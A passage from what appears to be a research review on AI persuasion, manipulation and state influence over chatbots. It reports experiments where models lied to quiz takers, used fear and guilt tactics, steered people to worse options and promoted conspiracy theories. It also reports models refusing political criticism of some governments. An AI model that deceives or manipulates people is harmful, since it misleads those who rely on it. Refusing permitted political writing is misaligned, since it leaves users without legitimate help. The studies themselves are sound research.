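The free-rider problem applies to signing a petition as well as to joining a protest. Tullock's farmer would refuse to sign for the same reason that he refuses to march. The models persuaded many people to act anyway, at least when acting required almost nothing of them.

The biggest difference is the cost. Suppose a conversation makes taking part feel worth £2 more to someone. That is more than enough to get her to fill in a one-minute form. But if a march carries a 1% chance of losing a job worth £20,000 to her, the expected cost is £200, and an extra £2 will sway her only if she had almost decided to go. Even so, weak persuasion could start a riot in Granovetter's crowd if it reached the right person.

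Signing was also safe and fairly private. The campaign group received the participant's name, but her neighbours and employer didn't see her sign. In a dictatorship, signing a petition against facial recognition with one's name and email address would be neither safe nor private, and it would probably have been much harder for the model to get signatures there.

Participants also acted immediately, on a petition page one click away from the end of the conversation. Someone whom a chatbot persuades on Tuesday to join a march on Saturday has four days to cool off, read about police preparations and hear what her family thinks. Making a concrete plan is meant to help people follow through after such a delay, but an experiment in which people act at once can't show how well it does so.

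Finally, participants in these experiments didn't have to consider what others would do. Signing a petition with ten names is no riskier than signing one with 10,000, but people who march in a group of ten could easily be arrested. Kuran's and Granovetter's theories are mainly about how the decision to protest depends on what others do. To start or stop a protest, a model would need to change what people expect of one another, and the petition and donation experiments didn't measure those expectations.

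### Talking people out of acting

Both studies tested whether models could get people to do something, whereas a ruler who fears a revolt wants to keep people from acting. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can talk people out of a protest, or talk a soldier out of refusing an order.

The closest experiment is about voting. Lin and colleagues, whose work on candidate preferences appears in the previous section, also had their models try to influence turnout in the United States in 2024. A model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump tried to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to. For the second group, the instructions suggested arguments such as that voting takes time and effort, that a single vote won't change the outcome, and that abstaining can be a form of protest. The first two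 are Tullock's argument against joining a revolution, applied to an election.

The 2,306 participants rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of conversation. Supporters of the model's candidate became about 2.5 points more likely to vote. This average is small partly because most participants had already rated themselves at or near 100. Among supporters who had been less than certain, those who talked to a model on their own side ended 4 to 5 points higher than those who talked to one on the other side.

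The attempt to discourage opponents failed. Their stated chance of voting rose by 0.2 points in one group and 0.4 in the other, and the margins of error make an average fall of even one point unlikely. Lack of room can't explain this, since people who started at 100 could still have lowered their answer. Participants also don't seem to have been on their guard from the start. According to the researchers' own description of the American experiment, participants were told beforehand that the AI was neutral and learned about its instructions afterwards, although Nature Asia reported that the voters in these experiments knew the model would try to persuade them.

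Several things could have weakened the discouragement. The model also had to try to change which candidate the voter preferred in the same conversation, and talking about an important election may remind people why they want to vote. In one published example, the model said it would explore why the voter's ballot might not matter, then wrote about Trump's judicial appointments for the rest of the message. No group had a neutral conversation for comparison, so a small discouraging effect could be hidden if answering questions about the election made everyone keener to vote. The voters were also only a few weeks or months from a presidential election, and most had firmly decided to take part.

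Even encouraging people to vote did not work reliably. In Canada, the models had no clear overall effect on how likely their candidates' supporters were to vote. In Poland, they had a clear overall effect on supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski but not on supporters of Karol Nawrocki. Only the American experiment tested discouragement, because in the other two countries the researchers told the models not to influence whether opposing voters turned out. All of these figures measure stated intentions rather than actual turnout.

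### The same methods in either direction

Little in the technology favours action over inaction. Lin and colleagues turned a model that encouraged voting into one that discouraged it by changing a few phrases in its instructions. Most of the strategies in the petition experiments can be reversed just as easily. A model could prompt a would-be protester to imagine her regret if she went to prison and her children had to live with relatives. It could describe her as a responsible person who doesn't take such risks, give her evidence that earlier marches achieved nothing, or help her make a firm plan to visit her sister on the day of the protest. An opposition group with its own model could use the same four techniques to persuade her to attend.

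The effects wouldn't necessarily be the same size. A rise of 20 percentage points in petition signing can't become a 20-point fall in protest in a country where only 5% of people would otherwise protest. Someone who plans to join a dangerous march has also probably thought about it a great deal, whereas someone may sign a petition they had never thought about because a friendly program prompts them to.

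The petition experiments suggest that models are best at mobilising people who already agree. In a country where many people secretly dislike the government, this could help the opposition more than the government, if the opposition can reach those people. A government could use the same ability to get loyal citizens to attend rallies or inform on their neighbours, as the Nazis' radio broadcasts seem to have done. Discouraging its opponents may be harder, if they respond as American voters do.

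But those voters had nothing to fear from voting. Huang's participants became less willing to protest after seeing a single piece of crude propaganda, perhaps because it reminded them of a government that could punish them. A chatbot in such a country could discuss the same government calmly and knowledgeably, and much of what it said about the risks of protesting would be true.

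## Controlled experiments in which the model works against the participant

The people who signed petitions or gave to Save the Children after talking to a model may well have been glad they did. To test whether a model can leave people worse off, researchers have to give it a goal that conflicts with the participant's and have a way to tell whether the participant lost. Few experiments meet both conditions.

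### A quiz with an adviser who may be lying

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, come closest. In their main experiment, 888 Americans each took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 could chat with a human persuader, and 354 could chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. A round with a persuader went like this:

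1. The quiz taker saw a question, such as whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on a ship called the *Beagle*.
2. A computer secretly told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, choosing at random for each question.
3. The two chatted for two or three minutes.
4. The quiz taker chose an answer and rated her confidence in it from 0 to 100.

Some questions tested general knowledge. Others offered a real answer and an invented one, such as the "Shiamesh" civilisation, and the rest asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher two weeks later. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans each won £10, twice the fee for taking part. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to look anything up.

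When Claude had to argue against the *Beagle* as the name of Darwin's ship, it told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

A second experiment, with 559 people, used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both experiments.

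| Persuader | Quiz takers working alone | Steered to the right answer | Steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points and Claude by 15.1, but the models faced different questions. Claude's included forecasts, for which persuaders had only a recent trend to go by. Without those, Claude's lies lowered accuracy by about 19 points. On the two kinds of question that both models faced, quiz takers followed Claude's misleading advice 40% of the time and DeepSeek's 35% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance.

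The first version of the article, with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author, covered only Claude, and its title stated without qualification that language models are more persuasive than incentivised humans. The DeepSeek results support a more modest claim. DeepSeek was better than humans at misleading people, but not clearly better overall or when it argued for the right answer. Even that comparison is a little unreliable, because the human persuaders had taken part in the earlier experiment.

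### What the lies cost

In the first experiment, quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. When Claude steered them toward wrong answers, they got 55.1% right. This drop of 15.1 percentage points means they lost more than a fifth of their correct answers. Human liars lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. In the second experiment, DeepSeek lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, from 75.3% to 57.8%.

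The persuasion rate counts only people whose answers could have changed in the direction Claude argued. About 70% of people would have answered correctly without help, so Claude's lies changed the answers of roughly 15.1/70.2, or 22%, of those it could have misled. When it told the truth, it corrected 12.2/29.8, or 41%, of those who would have been wrong. Claude was therefore nearly twice as good at correcting mistakes as at causing them. The loss in the table is bigger than the gain because there were more people to mislead than to correct.

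Over a whole quiz, Claude would try to persuade a quiz taker with about five true arguments and five false ones. She would get 68.8% of the answers right, slightly less than someone working alone, but would feel much surer of them. Average confidence was 78.9 with Claude and 66.5 alone.

This is a clean test of loss because every question had a right answer, the quiz takers wanted to find it, and the persuader was randomly assigned to help or mislead them. In most persuasion experiments, nobody can say whether the participants' old or new opinions were better. Here the lies plainly caused false beliefs, which is the second of the four tests for a loss, and reduced a measured good, which is the third. They also pass a small version of the fourth, because someone trying to win a quiz would reject an answer as soon as she learned it was wrong. The first test, moving away from an earlier view,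 is the only one Liu and colleagues couldn't apply to individuals, because quiz takers didn't answer before the chat.

Liu and colleagues gave £10 prizes to the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, rather than paying £1 per question. All 50 prizes were awarded however accurate the quiz takers were, so Claude's lies could change who won but not the total they won.

The stakes were also very low. Participants were guaranteed at least the £5 fee, and they didn't have to explain a changed quiz answer to their friends. Liu and colleagues point out that they also had no particular reason to distrust their partner. A citizen who hears from a government chatbot that a march has been called off does have a reason to distrust it, and she has much more to lose by wrongly believing or wrongly dismissing the message.

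### Why people stopped believing the model

Claude's advantage over humans shrank during the quiz. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but the gap narrowed by about a point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead shrank in much the same way. The humans stayed as persuasive as they were at the start.

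Nearly all of this decline came from the questions on which the models lied. The quiz takers got no feedback on their answers during the quiz, so they could catch a lie only if they already knew the answer. People who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one seem to have trusted Claude less afterwards. They followed its advice 72.6% of the time before this experience and 60.5% after it. The same experience with a human made almost no difference.

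Well-informed people are more likely to catch a lie and to ignore the next one, which may explain part of this drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' confidence helped them at first but counted against them once people saw through it. A mistake is easier to forgive in someone who sounded unsure than in someone who sounded certain. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, and both models used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" and fewer such as "maybe". Claude's use of the emphatic words statistically accounted for part of its advantage.

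The pattern fits Mercier's view that people are wary of sources that have misled them. But these models lied half the time, often about things that many people know, so the results don't show that a chatbot that lied more selectively would soon lose its users. A government's chatbot could give accurate recipes and train times for months and lie only about how many people had joined a strike. Its users would have few chances to catch it, and the accurate answers would have given them good evidence that it was usually right.

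Neither model refused to lie, although the researchers used no special technique to get round their safety training. The researchers did tell the models that the quiz was a game and that their partner had agreed to be lied to. This was broadly true, so the models' willingness to lie is less worrying than it sounds. But a propagandist could tell a model the same thing, and it would have no way of checking.

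### Policies, investments and supplements

In the largest experiment on manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of country and topic.

- *Public policy.* Participants considered a policy that was under debate in their country. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus, $3 in the United States, to a campaign group.
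- *Finance.* Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and stake a real bonus of $1 on the strategy they had chosen.
- *Health.* Participants compared two food supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One worked better but had more side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a short trial of the supplement.

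The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, rated their views again and then faced the two practical choices. About a third of participants read cards that presented one side's case. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, whose hidden goal was to win them over to one side. About half of this group talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics (*explicit steering*), and the others talked to a version given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive (*non-explicit steering*).

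Participants who started on the model's side, or exactly in the middle, could change by becoming more convinced, and those who started on the other side could change by crossing the midpoint. The table shows where the conversations clearly did better or worse than the cards.

| Subject | View strengthened | View reversed | Practical step | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both better | Both better | Both better (petition) | No clear difference |
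| Finance | Both better, explicit steering best | Both better | No clear difference (adviser) | Both better |
| Health | Non-explicit steering worse | Explicit steering better | No clear difference (adviser) | No clear difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues think that people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them, in which case part of the effect in finance came from good teaching. In health, participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious and kept it close to its script. The health cards were also unusually persuasive because they presented their arguments as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which made them harder for the model to outperform.

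### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when Gemini was given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on outsiders.

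The relative difference is smaller when counted by person rather than by reply. If cues appeared independently in each of five replies, about 84% of people under explicit steering and 37% of those under non-explicit steering would see at least one. But cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

Yet people's opinions on policy and their willingness to sign changed about as often in both groups. Across the three subjects, explicit steering did clearly better only at strengthening views on investments and reversing views on supplements. A ruler who wants to shift opinion may gain little by telling his chatbot to play on people's fears, since telling it which side to argue for produces most of the effect.

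People changed their views more often when their conversations contained attacks on outsiders or attempts to make them distrust their surroundings, and less often when the conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt. No cue was clearly associated with what people did. The researchers didn't assign the cues at random, so people's reactions may have led to the cues instead of resulting from them. For example, a model may turn to guilt after a person has rejected its better arguments.

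### Changing a choice without causing a loss

Akbulut and colleagues chose at random which side the model would argue for, so their results don't show that Gemini harmed thousands of people. Suppose two participants both plan to put 60% of their money in the riskier fund, and the model talks one up to 85% and the other down to 30%. The experiment counts both changes as successes. But if the riskier fund suits both participants, the first has gained and the second has lost, and the reverse is true if the steady fund suits them both.

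Staking the bonus is even harder to count as a loss. Participants heard that the money might double, stay the same or halve. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a $1 stake would return about $1.17 on average, so anyone the model persuaded to invest would have made a sensible bet. The petition didn't go against participants' stated opinions either, because the researchers showed each person only one that agreed with her final view.

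These results pass the first test because many people moved away from an earlier view. They don't show that people ended up with false beliefs about a policy or a fund. Some participants agreed to part with money, but for things they had come to want. The fourth test would require knowing what each person would have chosen with all the facts, which is impossible for an invented supplement because there are no facts about it. Process harm is easier to establish because the model used pressure and hid its aim. This wronged the participants in a small way even if they chose well.

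Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up, pay or give, although their opinions strengthened less often, so opinion and action again diverged. However, Akbulut and colleagues pooled the different groups within each country for these comparisons. Indian participants may therefore have been more willing to say yes to anything, including after reading the cards, rather than more influenced by the model.

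### Hidden aims and conspiracy theories

In two further experiments, the model had a harmful aim from the start. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), 233 people talked to an AI agent about financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. One group's agent tried to help them. The second group's agent had a hidden aim of steering them to a worse option, and the third group's agent had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

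In the financial decisions, 62.3% of people shifted towards harmful options with the second agent and 35.8% with the helpful one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The tactics did not increase these shifts, consistent with Akbulut and colleagues' findings on policy.

These effects are large, and the options, unlike the supplements, were ranked from better to worse. But the researchers did the ranking, and a participant might disagree with them about how to end a quarrel with a friend. The decisions were hypothetical, so participants didn't face the consequences. Even with the helpful agent, more than a third of participants moved towards a harmful financial option, which suggests that the better choice was not always obvious.

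*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) used the second test. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. The ordinary version did nearly as well. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them.

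A second conversation, in which the model corrected what it had said, reversed the new beliefs. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This is encouraging if whoever writes the instructions wants people to know the truth. The result contrasts with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims did not make a model more persuasive on policy questions. True statements alone can support either side of a debate about a sugar tax, but few support the claim that the moon landing was staged.

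Believing a conspiracy theory may do a person no harm, or it may harm her seriously if it leads her to refuse a vaccine. In politics, the effect also depends on which side the theory helps. A government might spread a theory that foreign agents organise every protest, and an opposition might spread one about the president's health. The experiment gives little reason to think that the model would be better at promoting one than the other.

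### Whether people notice, and whether a warning helps

Evidence from shopping suggests that people often fail to notice when a chatbot is steering them, and that noticing may not protect them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one shopper in four noticed the steering, and marking the products as "Sponsored" did not clearly reduce it. In a second experiment described in the paper, some people recognized that the assistant was steering them and still frequently chose the product it was promoting.

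The second result is understandable, because a shopper may realise that an assistant is steering her towards a certain kettle and still decide that the kettle is good. Covert steering of purchases, like steering between two funds, results in a loss only if the promoted product is worse or more expensive than the one she would otherwise have bought.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a program that reads a conversation as it happens and warns the user, by means of a cartoon dog, when the chatbot tries something manipulative. It looks for five patterns:

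- flattery or excessive agreement;
- favouring a particular brand;
- pretending to have human feelings or memories;
- slipping in changes that the user didn't ask for;
- harmful advice.

In one experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to work against them. One group had no protection. Two groups learned about the chatbot's patterns of behaviour beforehand, an approach called *prebunking*, and two got a warning when the program detected a pattern. In each pair, one group also had to write a response to the prompt, which was meant to make them think.

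People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without protection and 53.7% when they got a simple warning at the right moment. None of the other versions made a clear difference. People who got the same warning but also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish from either figure. With about 30 people in each group, the researchers may have missed a moderate benefit of prebunking or of making people write, and the size of the 18-point drop is uncertain.

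Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. Those who got the helpful warnings didn't flag more than the others, and were no more likely to report afterwards that they had been aware of the manipulation. Participants flagged flattery least often, 4% of the time, and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. They flagged pretending to be human most often, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the advice that came with it.

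So a warning can change what people do without improving their ability to recognise manipulation, perhaps just by making them hesitate. Hesitation is useful when the advice is bad, but a warning that appears too often may make people hesitate over all advice and lose the benefit of good advice. People also get used to warnings. Earlier research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that repeated security warnings lose their effect, though varying the warnings' appearance slows this.

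Telling readers that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, and "Sponsored" labels did little to help shoppers. Those labels describe the source once and leave the reader to work out what to do about it. The dog's warning, by contrast, concerned a particular reply and came just before the person had to decide.

A warning program also has to be independent of the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore used a model with published weights, so that people might eventually run the detector on their own computers without sending their conversations to another company. In a dictatorship, that would help only those who could obtain the program and were willing to risk the police finding it. A government could also supply its own program, which would warn people about foreign news.

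### What ethics rules leave unknown

In all these experiments, participants risked losing a few pounds or a quiz prize, or forming a mistaken opinion. University and company ethics committees expect researchers to get participants' consent, keep the risk low and tell them the truth afterwards. Liu and colleagues told participants who each persuader was and gave them the correct answers. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood.

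These rules are right, but each one limits what the experiments can show. Because the stakes are low, nobody knows whether people become harder or easier to mislead when more depends on the answer. They might check more carefully before risking their savings than before choosing a quiz answer, but a frightened person with an hour to decide whether to leave the city may believe the first confident voice she hears. An experiment with a £10 prize can't settle this, and one with a £50 prize probably couldn't either.

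Consent also changes the situation. A participant who has signed a consent form knows that researchers are running the conversation and may reasonably assume they won't let anything terrible happen to her. She may follow advice she would question at home, or she may suspect a trick, as many of Milgram's participants did.

The debriefing prevents researchers from finding out how long the damage lasts. In the 2026 study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues could wait at least five months before asking people about the same policies again, because either opinion was harmless. Researchers may not let a participant believe for six months that a useless pill will cure her in order to measure how long the belief lasts. They therefore know much more about how long honest persuasion lasts than about how long deception does. Belief in lies may fade faster, because people come across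 evidence against them, but the Germans who still held anti-Semitic beliefs fifty years after their schooling are a reason not to assume this.

Researchers also can't seek out the people who are probably most at risk, such as those who are lonely, ill or already dependent on a chatbot, and then try to make their lives worse. They can't keep such an experiment going for a year either. The quiz involved ten short chats and the policy study involved one conversation, whereas a high-control group works on its members for months.

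Researchers could narrow some of these gaps without hurting anyone. They could measure how well a model talks people out of harmful decisions they were about to make. The stakes could be higher than would be acceptable if the model were talking people into such decisions, though Claude's results show that a model needn't be equally good at both. Researchers could also give participants £200 at the start and let a deceptive model cause them to lose part of it, so that everyone still left with more money than they came with. The loss would count as real under the third test, though people may be more careless with a windfall than with their wages.

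### Manipulation as a risk category

Developers have begun to test models for manipulation before release, but they disagree on how much weight to give it. Google is the most explicit. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation within Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on the most dangerous capabilities its models might develop. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to systematically change users' beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

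Google used the methods of Akbulut and colleagues to test Gemini 3 Pro for this risk, and has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments. King calls them the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring AI manipulation "in the real world". It is safer to rely on King's caveat that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

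The level concerns severe harm, but the test measures whether people give up part of a small bonus. If a new model doubled the odds that participants would stake their dollar, nobody would know whether severe harm had become twice as likely, slightly more likely or no more likely. King reports that Google is exploring how to study higher-stakes conversations ethically, including ones about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to test audio, video and images. Until those studies are done, the company has to decide how much it can infer about large effects from small ones.

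The definition also covers only direct conversation with a model, which is narrower than a citizen of a dictatorship might want. It would exclude a model that wrote ten thousand newspaper articles for a ministry. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments likewise did not test models as tools for producing propaganda, or models' effects on groups and whole societies.

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it mainly to rules about how people may use its products. Akbulut and colleagues cite its December 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as one of several documents that deal with manipulation or related concepts. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside new models, sometimes do so too. Developers can set rules on whether a model may try to manipulate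 people, as well as thresholds for how well it could do so if told to. Gemini's results suggest that they need to assess both attempts and capability, since the number of manipulative cues was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

Neither approach does much to restrain a government that runs its own copy of the model. A usage rule binds customers who fear losing their account, and a threshold binds the company that adopted it. A ministry that downloads a model with published weights hasn't agreed to either one. DeepSeek v3, which misled American quiz takers more successfully than paid humans did, has published weights.

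## Audits of chatbots and influence campaigns under state control

A government can influence a chatbot's answers without running the chatbot. Developers may train the model on text from the government's newspapers, or the government's laws may require them to block certain answers. Researchers look for both effects by *auditing* models, which means asking several models, or one model in several languages, the same questions and comparing the answers.

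### From state newspapers to a model's answers

State media can affect a model roughly as follows:

1. A government writes an article and has many newspapers print it, while its censors remove criticism.
2. Other websites copy the article. It is free to read, whereas many independent publishers charge readers or block the programs that collect web pages.
3. A developer trains a model on billions of collected pages. The model learns which words tend to follow which, and phrases that recur often influence it more.
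4. A user asks about politics. The model relies most on text in the language of the question, so a question in Chinese brings out more of what the Chinese state has published.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this account in six studies. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for wording from about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or one in 60. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

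Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so other sites had probably copied most of the text. Counting pages by website would therefore miss much of the state's influence. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted by website in a different collection and traced only 0.2% of Chinese pages to state media.

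Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the output of commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state articles. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained versions of Llama 2, an open model whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted articles, another on unscripted articles about similar topics from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the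 time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer changed from describing China as an autocracy to "China is a democratic country".

The comparison between scripted and unscripted articles is the best evidence that the state's wording matters, and that the effect doesn't come only from training on Chinese text. But the retrained model was trained on the propaganda last, and the most recent training data tends to influence a model most, so the effect may be smaller in commercial models.

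### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues then put political questions to commercial models in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each was originally in, and asked the assistants to choose the answer more favourable to its subject. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other subjects. The second figure is close to chance, so the models' answers weren't simply more favourable in Chinese whatever the subject.

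In a larger comparison, a language model acting as the judge chose the Chinese answer in 72.6% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 84.0% of GPT-4o's, so the newer and larger model showed the pattern more often. Both models are now old, but the researchers have since replicated several of the studies on newer ones.

People writing in Chinese may sincerely think better of their government than people writing in English do, which would produce the same gap. To address this, the researchers compared 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English mainly where the press was less free. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked in the same languages about the United States or China instead, so a general difference in tone between languages is an unlikely explanation.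 Sincere support remains a possible explanation, and it might be greater where people have heard little criticism.

These percentages also don't measure how slanted the answers were. If every Chinese answer were slightly kinder than the English one, the judge would prefer it 100% of the time.

### Text that governments write for machines

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, since China's propaganda department was writing for people. But *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to reach readers. The article count indicates the network's effort, but not whether it changed any model's answers. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian propaganda out of their multilingual model's data.

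Small languages are probably the easiest to flood with state media. In Li and colleagues' data, state media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Not all of these state media pages came from authoritarian governments. About 40% came from outlets that Li and colleagues class as independent, and their "controlled" category includes the American broadcasters Voice of America and Radio Free Asia.

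They found that controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. The recent jump in their share of state media pages happened mainly because independent broadcasters such as the BBC began to block the programs that collect training data.

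A chatbot that searches the web before answering can also pick up propaganda it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. An ordinary search would usually return other sources too, which should weaken the effect.

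### Rules that make a model refuse

China also controls chatbots directly, by making companies responsible for what their models write. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how this works:

1. Rules that took effect in August 2023 ban content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system.
2. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. According to CEIAS, a European research institute, 611 services had registered by November 2025.
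3. The company screens its training data, retrains the model and adds filters that block answers.
4. The regulator checks how models respond to sensitive questions, and can fine the company or shut it down.

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 3% of the time.

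Some answers were also completely wrong. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Another answer, on internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet according to law and never mentioned the system that blocks foreign websites.

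All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than whether the model came from China. This suggests that Chinese models don't answer differently simply because they learned from censored Chinese text, since asking in English should then have removed most of the gap. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If weaker technology or different customers explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have done badly on harmless topics too.

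The timing also fits, since ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least. But that is one model, and it came from a university, which may have been less cautious than a company. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that the rules caused the refusals. Still, the rules require companies to restrict this kind of content, so it would be surprising if they had no effect.

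American models can apply foreign restrictions too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board audited ten models, nearly all of them American. The board made identical requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones, although the researchers were in Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply.

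When asked for protest flyers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five that criticised Xi Jinping and produced all five that criticised Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi. It also refused flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, often citing criminal law. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the political requests, so Google doesn't seem to have applied a consistent policy. Osmonbekov notes that there is no evidence of Beijing deliberately manipulating the American companies. Whatever the reason for a refusal, a dissident gets no help from that model, but she could try another one.

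### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

An audit can show what a model writes, but not how it affects what readers believe or do, and none of these studies measured readers' opinions. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't show this either, because their models were used to argue for a position, while a slanted answer may be one mild sentence that the reader forgets.

Such answers could still matter because their readers usually can't tell that some of the wording came from the *People's Daily*, whereas people reading the newspaper itself know who publishes it and can allow for the bias. Waight and colleagues call this concealment of the source "laundering". It would weaken the wariness that Mercier expects people to show towards self-interested speakers.

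People also come across politics when they ask for something else. In a sample of political requests that Chinese-language users made to ChatGPT, Waight and colleagues found that half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, and only 30% were for information or an opinion. Classmates may read a student's slanted essay even if the student doesn't believe it.

On the other hand, a chatbot can't keep people from information they would never have asked for. The Beijing students Chen and Yang studied mostly ignored foreign news even when they had free access to it. Pan and Xu suggest that refusals do the most harm to people who know little about politics and ask out of curiosity, since well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system.

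Researchers could settle some of this by randomly giving people either a censored or a full answer to the same question, then asking what they believe about the government and how many others they think share their complaints. Doing this safely in China would be harder than auditing a model from abroad.

### AI in influence campaigns

Governments also use chatbots for routine propaganda work. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which publishes reports on accounts it has banned. In October 2026 it described a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI put the operation in the second-highest category on an impact scale, above any it had disrupted before.

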